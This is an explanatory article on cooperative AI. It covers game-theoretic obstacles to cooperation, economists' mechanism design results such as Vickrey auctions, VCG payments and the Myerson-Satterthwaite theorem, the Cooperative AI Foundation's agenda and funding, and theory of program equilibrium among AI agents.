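# Cooperative AI: using AI to design rules for cooperation, and when it helps with game-theoretic problems

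## What cooperative AI is and which problems it takes on

Cooperative AI is research on how artificial intelligence can help people, organisations and machines reach outcomes that are better for all of them, especially where their interests partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and its first agenda. An AI system might itself cooperate, as when a self-driving car lets another car merge, or it might help people cooperate, as when a translation program helps people who share no language to trade. It might also design or run the rules under which other parties deal with one another, such as a tax schedule, a road toll or a procedure for group decisions. Economists and lawmakers have mostly done this work by hand.

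The field borrows its basic concepts from game theory, where a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The parties' interests coincide entirely in some games and conflict entirely in others, such as chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most games fall in between and have mixed motives. The simplest games have two players with two options each. There are 144 distinct games of this kind if they are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four possible outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common.

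AI research had given much of its attention to the exceptions, games of pure conflict. Its most famous successes with games came in chess, go and two-player poker, partly because such games are tractable. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a computer can efficiently find the best strategy, which guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. But nobody can learn to cooperate by playing such a game. Dafoe and colleagues sorted research papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations. In papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward), around 10–15% of citations on multi-agent topics were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a rough way to sort papers, but the gap is wide enough that a good deal of missorting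 wouldn't erase it.

### Four games and four obstacles

Dafoe and colleagues use four small games to show why cooperation can fail even when it would leave everyone better off. It fails for a different reason in each game. Game theorists write a game like this as a table. One player, Row, picks a row, and the other, Column, picks a column. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

Suppose Row and Column are researchers who must each choose between working on problem C and problem D.

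| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row: D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If both choose C, each gets the highest payoff in the table. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The players can still fail to reach it, because Row may not know Column's preferences. If Row thinks the chance that Column will choose C is less than about 52%, Row expects to do better with D, and the two end up working apart, with payoffs of 0 and 0.5. Moving from there to C for both would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The only obstacle is that Row doesn't know what Column wants. Dafoe and colleagues call this a one-sided assurance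 game.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they go after it together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Knowing each other's interests is not enough to ensure that they cooperate.

| | Column: Stag | Column: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row: Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both hunters would rather have the stag, but the game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt hares. Even if they know every number in this table, neither can work out from the payoffs which equilibrium the other expects. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either can expect −0.1 from going after the stag and 0 from the hare, so a cautious hunter will choose the hare. The problem of which equilibrium the parties settle on when a game has several is called equilibrium selection. Talking solves it here. If Row says "stag" and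 Column believes it, Column will hunt the stag, and Row then does best by hunting it too. Row also has no reason to lie, since a hare is worth 0 whatever Column does.

Talk does much less in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other.

| | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Swerve** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row: Straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In this game too, each driver has a preferred equilibrium, but the two drivers prefer different ones, because each wants to go straight while the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin to decide. They then crash one time in four and average 0.75 each, less than if both had simply swerved. Row can announce "I am going straight", but Column can pretend not to have heard, or not believe it. Row needs a credible commitment, some visible way of being unable to turn the wheel. Column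 then gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, and so swerves. The commitment prevents the crash, but it also gives Row the larger share, and if both drivers commit at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

The prisoner's dilemma is the hardest of the four and the one researchers have studied most. The numbers below differ from those of Dafoe and colleagues but rank the outcomes in the same order.

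| | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore defects either way, and so does Column, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. A game in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. Better understanding does not help, because both players already know everything there is to know. Talking does not help either, because each would defect whatever the other said. Even a firm commitment fails if it is the wrong kind. For example, if Row promises to cooperate no matter what, Column defects and gets 3, while Row gets 0.

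A conditional commitment does work. Suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, Column cooperates. Column then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. But one player can seldom set up such a commitment alone, and institutions can help. If an authority fines every defector 1.5, the payoff from defecting falls from 3 to 1.5 when the other player cooperates, and from 1 to −0.5 when the other player defects. Cooperation is then each player's best choice whatever the other does.

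Repeating the game can have a similar effect without any authority. Suppose each round has a chance *d* of being followed by another, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Steady cooperation gives each player 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *d*). A player who defects now gets 3 once and 1 a round afterwards, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *d* is one half or more. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is constant defection, and the players again face the hunters' problem of which equilibrium to expect.

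Real cases combine these obstacles. Pandemic preparation, one of Dafoe and colleagues' two opening examples, involves all of them. States must understand one another's positions well enough to split the costs in a way each can accept. They must report outbreaks honestly, even though doing so may bring travel bans. They must keep promises to share supplies when they are most tempted to break them, and they need international bodies to maintain the arrangement.

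### What AI might add

Dafoe and colleagues match each obstacle with a capability that would help remove it: understanding, communication, commitment or institutions. AI can be a participant that has the capability or a tool that gives it to people.

Understanding is the most familiar to AI researchers, who already train systems to infer what a person wants from what the person does. With such a system, Row could learn Column's tastes before choosing a problem. This is difficult because people cannot state their own preferences completely, and they have reason to misstate them when interests conflict. Understanding can also undermine cooperation. If two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds and reason it through, they will see that they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth round, therefore none in the ninth, and so on back to the first. In experiments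 that Dafoe and colleagues cite, participants sometimes gave more to a common pot when they had to decide in a hurry, which suggests that reasoning may reduce cooperation among people too.

Communication gets harder as interests diverge, because each side has more to gain from deceiving the other. One remedy is the costly signal, an action that is too hard to fake. For example, a good grade in a difficult course gives an employer better evidence of ability than an applicant's own word. Another remedy is cryptography, which lets the owner of some information allow others to use it for one narrow purpose while keeping the rest private. For example, medical researchers could compute results from health records without seeing the records.

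Commitments differ in whether one party can make them alone and whether they are conditional. An invading general who burns the boats commits alone and unconditionally, while a legal contract needs several signatures. Conditional promises made by one party alone are rare, because that party must bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. The researchers hope that software will make such promises easier. In one of their traffic examples, where little is at stake, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind, and would let them pass if they could promise not to take the space. Human drivers have no way to make that promise, but cars controlled by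 programs that can bind themselves might.

In the agenda, institutions include parliaments and courts, but also conventions such as driving on one side of the road and the informal disapproval that keeps people from jumping a queue. Some start as habits and become rules. For example, users of a file-sharing network may begin by refusing to share with people who share nothing, and designers can then write the software to slow the service for those people. Dafoe and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

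Changing the game can leave the players' goals exactly as they were. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an agenda from September 2026, uses the term cooperation mechanism for an addition to an existing game that makes cooperation an equilibrium, and illustrates four of them from daily life:

- **Repetition.** A supplier gives good service today so as to keep a valuable customer.
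- **Reputation.** Sellers in an online marketplace behave well because future buyers will read their ratings.
- **Mediation.** Drivers hand the choice of route to a navigation system, which can allow for the traffic that other drivers will cause.
- **Contracts.** Roommates agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next visit from the cleaner.

None of these requires anyone to care about anyone else, which matters when a platform's designer has no say over its users' aims.

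### Whose problem, and who designs the rules

Researchers can study the same situation from the perspective of an individual or a planner. The individual wants to do well among others, as when a car needs to cross three lanes of traffic. The planner sets the rules for a group and aims to improve some measure of the group's welfare. For example, a planner might ask what toll would make the whole city's traffic flow better, or whether a navigation app could move all drivers to a better pattern of routes that each of them would still choose to follow. Researchers who take the individual's perspective look for a good strategy against the likely responses of others. For a planner with a large population, they study what pattern of behaviour the population settles into, which Dafoe and colleagues compare to a problem in statistical physics.

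They also distinguish cooperative AI from the better-known problem of AI alignment, which is to make an AI system pursue what its principal (the person or body it acts for) intends. Alignment is "vertical" because one party has the right to decide and the other should serve. Cooperative AI is fundamentally "horizontal" because it involves several principals whose wishes all count, and it takes those wishes as given. Solving the vertical problem does not guarantee a solution to the horizontal one. If two people each send a perfectly obedient AI assistant to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, each assistant will defect to maximize its owner's payoff, and both owners will get 1.

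The boldest proposal in the 2020 agenda is for human planners to decide what an institution should achieve and for an AI system to work out the rules. Economists have long worked back from a desired outcome to the rules that produce it, which they call mechanism design, and some already use computers to search for better auctions. Dafoe and colleagues expect machine learning to extend this method to settings too complicated to solve on paper and to let institutions use richer information. For instance, voting systems usually record only a ranking or a score for each option, while the online platform Polis also draws on opinions that people express in their own words.

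Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that a rule learned by a machine may perform better and yet be impossible to explain or prove anything about. How much that matters depends on why people accept their institutions. A better-performing but opaque voting rule is a gain if voters value elections for the results, but it may be a loss if they value being able to see how the votes turn into a winner. Dafoe and colleagues take the spread of mistrust in elections as a sign that simplicity and transparency matter a lot.

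A further difficulty is that people have to agree on the aim before an AI designer can search for rules to achieve it, and reaching that agreement is itself a cooperation problem. In Chicken, for example, a planner that maximises the sum of the payoffs faces a three-way tie at 2: both drivers swerve, or either one swerves alone. The drivers care a great deal which outcome it picks. Somebody has to add a view about fairness, and the parties who would gain from different views are the same ones who could not agree in the first place.

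### How the programme grew and where it stands

Dafoe and colleagues first drafted their agenda in August 2019 and finished it for a workshop at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Graepel and Dafoe (2020) opened the workshop with a talk that shared the agenda's title. The following May, Dafoe (2021) and several co-authors published *Cooperative AI*, a commentary in *Nature* that urged scientists to rethink artificial intelligence as deeply social. They also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with a commitment of 15 million dollars from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

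The foundation has become the field's main institution. Its board includes Allan Dafoe, Thore Graepel, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Its early grants included $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The field is still small. The foundation received 240 applications for its 2026 doctoral fellowships, 35% more than the year before, and chose 14 people, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

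The Cooperative AI Foundation defines the field more narrowly than the 2020 agenda did. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, a call for applicants open until 20 December 2026, rules out most work on aligning one AI system with one person. The foundation also gives much lower priority to problems in which all the agents share a goal, because it believes the most important failures of cooperation occur when goals differ. The top two of its six priority areas cover what AI agents can do that affects cooperation and what they tend to do. The other four are incentives for AI agents to cooperate, the monitoring and control of networks of agents, problems of unequal information, and AI that helps people cooperate.

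AI-designed rules for human groups belong to that last area. In its guide for applicants, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for tools that improve negotiation and collective decisions, or that design institutions, for high-stakes problems such as climate change, armed conflict and large-scale democracy. The AI system has to deal with the conflict of interest directly. A chatbot that summarises documents for negotiators would not qualify, and the foundation complains that it receives many such applications. It also does not expect to fund work on self-driving cars, the other opening example in 2020, unless they serve as a test case for something broader.

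The speed of AI progress accounts for much of this shift. In its advertisement for its first chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the foundation wrote that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than people had expected, and that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might have to change. It appointed Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, who is due to start in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026). The foundation plans to revise its research priorities in 2027.

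Larger funders now share a similar concern. On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm, to offer up to 10 million dollars for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents. According to the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the terms, most groups of agents still work for a single owner, but agents with different owners are beginning to interact on shared infrastructure, and making each model safe by itself will not be enough. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that most safety tests still examine one model in isolation.

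The call has four parts: realistic test environments, the science of how networks of agents behave, the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment, and methods for overseeing whole populations of agents. Individual projects can receive up to 1 million dollars, and the funders expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The part on protocols is closest to designing rules for cooperation, but those rules would govern AI agents, and none of the four parts covers rules for human groups.

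## How economists design mechanisms, and where cooperative AI departs from them

Economists were designing rules for self-interested people long before AI researchers took an interest. They start with the outcome they want and work back to rules that would produce it. They call a set of rules a mechanism if it turns people's actions or reports into outcomes, as an auction, a tax schedule or a voting rule does. They have also proved that no set of rules can achieve certain goals, and those proofs apply whether a person or an AI system designs the rules.

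### From a goal to a set of rules

Every problem in mechanism design has a social planner, which may be a person, a public body or an AI system. Suppose a planner has one painting and wants it to go to whichever of two people values it more. Ann would pay up to 10 for it and Ben up to 7, but each knows only their own figure, which economists call private information. If the planner just asks for the figures and gives the painting to whoever names the higher one, both will exaggerate. If the winner has to pay their own bid, both will bid less than the painting is worth to them, because paying full value leaves no gain. How much less depends on what each expects the other to bid, so if Ann underestimates Ben's bid, he may get the painting even though she values it more.

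*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, a 1961 paper by the economist Vickrey, proposed selling an item to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth 10 to Ann and 7 to Ben, and each bids that amount, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would have the same result for her, while a bid below 7 would lose her the painting. Ben gains nothing, but he could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Whatever others bid, a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so they can't gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

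A mechanism is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting its preferences truthfully. Vickrey's auction has the strongest form of this property, because honesty is best whatever anyone else does, so bidders don't need to guess one another's plans. But as Vickrey pointed out, the auction depends on the bidders not colluding and the seller not cheating. If Ann pays Ben to bid 1, she gets the painting for 1 and they have 6 to share. A seller who sees Ann's bid could slip in a fake one of 9.99. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold all the bids until the sale.

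A planner could write endlessly many other rules, with several rounds of bidding, entry fees or haggling. A result called the revelation principle makes it possible to prove things about all of them at once. Suppose the winner pays their own bid, and Ann and Ben each know only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Vickrey showed that each then does best to bid half of their value if the other does the same, so Ann bids 5 and Ben bids 3.5. Now suppose a computer asks both for their true values, halves them and enters the results as bids. Neither has a reason to lie to the computer, because it bids what they would have bid themselves. Both therefore report their true values, and the outcome is the same as before.

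The same trick works for any equilibrium of any game. A planner who wants to know whether a goal is achievable therefore only has to check mechanisms in which people report their private information and honesty is an equilibrium. In these mechanisms, honesty may be best only if the others are honest too, a weaker guarantee than Vickrey's auction gives. According to the Nobel Prize (2007) summary of the work that won that year's economics award, these simplified mechanisms aren't meant to describe real institutions. Researchers find the best one on paper and then translate it back into something people could use.

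### Voting, where no money changes hands

Many group decisions involve no payments, and the oldest impossibility results concern these. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied methods that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required a method to handle every possible set of individual rankings, to place A above B if everybody does, and to base the group's ranking of A and B only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that the only methods that meet all these conditions copy the ranking of one fixed person, a dictator. This holds even if everyone reports their ranking honestly.

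A voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for a second choice. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant voting system can rule out this kind of strategic voting unless it involves chance. Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same conclusion. The formal version in *Strategyproof Mechanisms*, an online explainer, assumes that voters may hold any ranking, that there are at least three outcomes, and that each outcome can win under some set of votes. Under these conditions, only a dictatorship makes honest voting always the best choice.

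The incentive to vote dishonestly disappears when there are only two options, because a voter in a simple majority vote never gains by backing the one they like less. Randomness helps a little when there are more options. If officials draw one ballot at random and follow it, everyone should vote honestly, but the group may end up with an outcome that nearly all its members dislike.

### Payments that make honesty pay

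Another solution is to use money, because a voter who cares more can be made to pay more. Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether to build a playground. After subtracting each person's equal share of the cost, it would be worth +6 to Ann, −3 to Ben and −2 to Cara. The total is +1, so a planner who wants the greatest total should build it. But the planner doesn't know these figures, and if the planner simply asked, Ann would overstate her gain and Ben and Cara would overstate their losses.

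Theodore Groves proposed that if the project goes ahead, each person receive the sum of the values that everyone else reported, or pay it if the sum is negative. Ann pays 5, Ben receives 4 and Cara receives 3. When these payments are added to what the playground is worth to each person, everyone ends up with 1, the total for the group. Nobody can then gain by steering the decision away from what is best for the group. But the planner has to put in 2 to cover the difference between what Ann pays and what Ben and Cara receive.

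Edward Clarke's version avoids that cost. It subtracts from each person's payment the best total that the others could have had if that person's wishes had not counted. Economists call the whole family Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms. In the notation of Yi, Wang and Li (2018), in *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments*, person *i* receives

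Σ *v*ⱼ(chosen option) − max Σ *v*ⱼ(any option),

where *v*ⱼ is the value that person *j* reports and both sums leave out person *i*. The second term does not depend on anything *i* reports, so it does not affect *i*'s reasons for honesty. In the playground case, Ben and Cara would have chosen not to build if Ann had not counted, for a total of 0 instead of −5, so Ann pays 5. Ben and Cara do not change the decision and pay nothing. Vickrey's auction follows the same formula, since Ann's presence there costs Ben a painting worth 7 to him, and 7 is what she pays.

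The group can't keep Ann's payment of 5. If Ben and Cara shared it, Ben could report −3.9 instead of −3 and raise the shared payment to 5.9, and the playground would still go ahead. So the group loses 5 to get a playground worth 1 to it, and would have been better off with neither the playground nor the payment.

Economists have shown that this problem extends well beyond this example. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the mechanisms Groves proposed are the only ones that always choose the best option and make honesty each person's best strategy whatever others do. Holmstrom (1979) extended this result to many cases in which people can hold only a narrower range of preferences. Yi and colleagues credit Green and Laffont with also showing that if people may value the options in any way,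 none of these mechanisms always balances its budget, meaning that payments in equal payments out. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that in a broad class of situations, any mechanism that nobody can manipulate almost always misses the best outcome.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI-designed rules, attributes the budget result to Gibbard and Satterthwaite. This is inexact, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about votes without payments, and Walker presented his own result as covering situations that theorem does not.

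The size of the waste depends on what people might want. Yi and colleagues note that if no option can harm anyone, Clarke's payments never add up to more than the value of the decision. They prove that without limits on preferences, the waste can exceed any ceiling, even one that rises with the benefits people get.

Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, examined what using Groves's method for a real public project would require. The government would have to commit to the announced rule, since people who expected the rule to change would have a reason to misreport. Any two people could defeat the method by both claiming that the project was enormously valuable to them, because each one's claim would raise the other's subsidy. In a large population, each answer is also so unlikely to change the decision that people have little reason to think carefully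 about their answers. To reduce the cost of the subsidies, Green and Laffont proposed asking only a random sample, and found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one simulated case, it was about 1,300 people out of 100 million.

### One buyer and one seller

All these results require honesty to be the best strategy whatever others do. If it only has to be best when others are honest too, a mechanism can choose the best option and balance its budget, as Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979. But some people may then expect to lose by taking part, and unless someone such as a state can force them to, they can refuse, as a buyer can refuse to deal with a seller.

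Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied voluntary trade between a buyer and a seller who has one indivisible object. Each trader knows only their own value for the object, and the two values are statistically independent. Both traders are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain. Each value can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so neither trader can be sure in advance that a deal makes sense. No outsider contributes money. Under these assumptions, they proved that no rules can make trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

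Suppose the seller's value *s* and the buyer's value *b* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and in those cases the average gap is 1/3. If they traded in all of those cases, their expected combined gain would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 per meeting.

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would achieve this. The buyer would pay *s* and the seller would receive *b*. Neither could gain by lying, because each one's stated value would affect only the other's payment. But someone would have to cover the difference, *b* − *s*, on every trade. This subsidy would average 1/6 per meeting, which is as much as the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no fully efficient rule can work with a smaller subsidy.

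Without a subsidy, the planner has to give up some good trades. A buyer who values the object highly can pretend to value it less, so the rules must leave such buyers enough gain to make honesty worthwhile. This gain must average at least 1 − *b* per trade. Sellers can likewise pretend to value the object more, so their gain must average at least *s*. Together the traders must get at least 1 − (*b* − *s*) on average, but a trade creates only *b* − *s*. The average gap between their values across these trades must therefore be at least 1/2.

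If the traders make a deal whenever *b* is higher, the average gap is only 1/3. The planner gives up the least gain by ruling out the trades with the smallest gaps until the average reaches 1/2. This happens when the rule requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least 1/4. The traders then trade in 9/32 of meetings, and expected gains are 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, about 84% of the ideal.

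A simple game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson reaches that figure. Each trader writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.3 then asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they don't trade, though a deal would have been worth 0.2 to them in total. Even so, no rule without a subsidy does better on average than this equilibrium.

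*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares the best rule with an even simpler one, in which the planner sets a price of 1/2 and the traders accept or reject it. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out which rule earns the most for a broker when the two traders can trade only through that broker.

| Rule | When the traders make a deal | Expected gains from trade | Share of the ideal |
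|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with a subsidy of 1/6 | *b* is higher than *s* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | *b* is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *s* is below 1/2 and *b* above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Most profitable rule for a broker | *b* is higher by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The fixed price does well given how little information it requires. Traders don't have to guess each other's values, and the planner needs to know only the average value. Kang and Vondrák prove that if both traders' values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average secures at least half of the ideal gains, whatever the distribution. The broker's rule illustrates what can go wrong when whoever runs a mechanism also profits from it. It destroys half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of the rest.

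### What this leaves for AI to do

The limit of 9/64 does not depend on who or what designs the rule. Even a neural network trained on billions of simulated bargains could do no better if the assumptions hold and the traders play an equilibrium. Economists still build on the theorem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) uses it as the starting point for negotiations over several assets at once, such as patent portfolios. AI can help in such cases only by changing one of the assumptions, or by finding good rules for problems that no theorem has settled.

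Several assumptions of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem can change. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* surveys work that finds the losses shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so a system that finds more trading partners may do more good than one that searches for cleverer rules. The survey also cites a case in which two traders can trade efficiently with the help of a third party who has no private information but can absorb surpluses and shortfalls. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* points out that the distribution of information matters too. The theorem requires the two traders' values to be independent and to come from continuous ranges. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own counterexample without continuous ranges, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces a deal exactly when the buyer values the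 good more than the seller does.

The most direct change would be to reduce how much information is private. If an AI system could work out the seller's value from records that both sides trusted, the seller could no longer gain by exaggerating it, and so might refuse to hand over the records. A similar problem arises with AI agents that always report their owners' values honestly. They would remove the obstacle if everyone had to use them, but an owner who could choose would often do better with an agent that misstated the owner's value.

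Economists also lack theorems for many design problems. They worked out the most profitable auction for a single item more than 40 years ago, but Tacchetti and colleagues report that auctions with two bidders and two items remain only partly solved. The calculations grow exponentially as the description of people's values gets finer. Taxes are harder still, because the best schedule depends on how productive people are and how they weigh income against leisure. In these areas a computer search may well find better rules than people have, and neural networks have already designed auctions that earn more than the best previously known.

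### How the two fields differ

In classical mechanism design, the planner usually designs the whole game, deciding what people may do, what they must report and what follows from it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result covers every bargaining game that the two traders could choose to join. Much of cooperative AI instead adds something to a game that people are already playing, such as the reputations and contracts among Tewolde's cooperation mechanisms. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an AI planner that could only reward or penalise the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, leaving the underlying game's payoffs unchanged. It first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection when cooperation became common and the total rewards large. The difference is one of emphasis, since economists have long studied taxes and subsidies that work in the same way.

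The two fields also differ over who enforces the rules. The revelation principle assumes that someone will collect the reports and carry out the announced rule. Green and Laffont needed a government that would keep its word, and Vickrey needed someone honest to hold the bids. States negotiating over a pandemic have no such authority above them. Dafoe and colleagues therefore include informal norms and promises between equals in their agenda, and some theorists study agents that can read each other's code and so need no outside enforcer. A proof that assumes an enforcer may be of little use in cases without one.

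A mechanism designer can change the players' incentives but not their abilities, whereas in cooperative AI somebody often builds some of the players as well. Dafoe and colleagues still take the players' basic preferences as given, but they treat abilities such as understanding others or making binding promises as things engineers can add. They also expect machines to differ from people in ways that matter for the theory. Machines may follow the principles of rational choice more closely and exchange far more information, but they may also cooperate only with partners who behave in a narrow range of ways. For example, self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at junctions.

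Economists value proofs because a proven result doesn't need to be tested case by case. They can prove, for example, that each bidder in Vickrey's auction does best by bidding honestly. For a neural network that sets taxes, there is usually no such proof, only a record of how well it did with the people or simulations that researchers tried it on. That record is weak evidence of how the network would do with a different population, or with people who have had a year to look for loopholes. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that more powerful models are often harder to interpret, and advise researchers to identify the problems where the extra complexity is justified.

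A proof about ideal players can mislead too, because real people depart from the ideal in regular ways. Tacchetti and colleagues note that many people like equal shares even when contributions differ, and that people often think only a step or two ahead about what others will do. A planner trained on records of actual play can exploit these habits. In principle it could even beat the 9/64 limit if real traders were more honest than the theory assumes, but the limit would apply again if they learned that they could profit by exaggerating.

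### A new field or a new label?

Few of the differences between cooperative AI and economists' mechanism design are new. Economists used simulations of imperfectly rational agents long before neural networks, though they had to decide by hand what kinds of policy to consider. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus urged AI researchers to study cases in which interests partly conflict, and sorted the problems in much the way that Dafoe and colleagues did in 2020. Some of the work closest to AI-designed rules doesn't use the name "cooperative AI". Tacchetti and colleagues call theirs "deep mechanism design" and place it within "differentiable economics". It is reasonable to suspect that cooperative AI is largely a new label for existing research.

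Dafoe and colleagues concede that their definition may look too broad, since it covers everything from mechanism design to translation software. They answer that a field shouldn't be judged by its overlap with other fields, just as calling biology applied chemistry isn't very informative. They see a field as a bet on which conversations will be productive. Their bet is that researchers in AI, economics, biology and political science would learn more from one another if they shared a problem and a vocabulary, and that they wouldn't talk without some deliberate effort.

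That reply gives up any claim that the ingredients are new. It also makes the field's worth depend on whether its results would have come about without it, which nobody can observe directly. The citation counts in the 2020 agenda support the reply a little, since they suggest that machine-learning researchers paid relatively more attention than economists did to games in which nobody can cooperate.

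## What theory says AI agents could do that people cannot

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that AI agents need not resemble the people or firms that game theorists usually picture as players. In the usual picture, each player is unique, cannot see another's thoughts, and is free to change course until it acts. The owner of a program can run many copies of it, publish its code, let another party test it in a simulation, or lock it into a rule before play begins.

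Suppose two owners send copies of one program to play the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. The copies will probably choose alike, so each will probably get 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect, which favours cooperating. But neither copy's choice causes the other's, and each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over which reasoning is right, with evidential decision theory favouring cooperation and causal decision theory favouring defection. People hardly ever meet a copy of themselves, but a popular AI agent might do so every day. Conitzer and Oesterheld found little in the philosophical literature to help engineers build a learning system that cooperates with its copies.

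Simulation can create trust between strangers. In another of their examples, one player can hand $10 to a second, the money triples on the way, and the second player may send some of the $30 back. A self-interested second player would keep it all, so a self-interested first player gives nothing. If the second player is a program that the first can test beforehand, the first player can withhold the $10 from any program that keeps all the money in the test. A program that returns $15 gets to keep the other $15, and the first player comes out $5 ahead. This works only if the program can't tell the test from the real game.

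Binding commitments can help even when neither side dares to make them all at once. States that want to disarm can take small steps in turn, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a mathematical version in which players take turns deleting their own options. Players can't always reach a good outcome this way, and it is computationally hard to work out whether they can. But if they can also rule out particular ways of randomising, they can always reach cooperation. This would be odd to ask of a person, but a programmer could do it by committing to one line of code at a time.

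### Programs that read each other

Most of the theory concerns agents that can inspect each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit programs instead of choosing actions. A computer runs the programs, and each program can read the others' code before it acts. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only their own program.

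In the prisoner's dilemma, a very short program can serve as a conditional commitment that sustains cooperation. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 2. If Row submits anything else, even a program that always cooperates, the texts differ and Column's program defects, so Row gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once and there are no fines.

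Tennenholtz extended the idea to any game with any number of players. Programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. Each player submits a program that plays its part in the outcome if all the programs' texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs limit that player's payoff as much as they can. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems, and had long known similar ones for repeated games.

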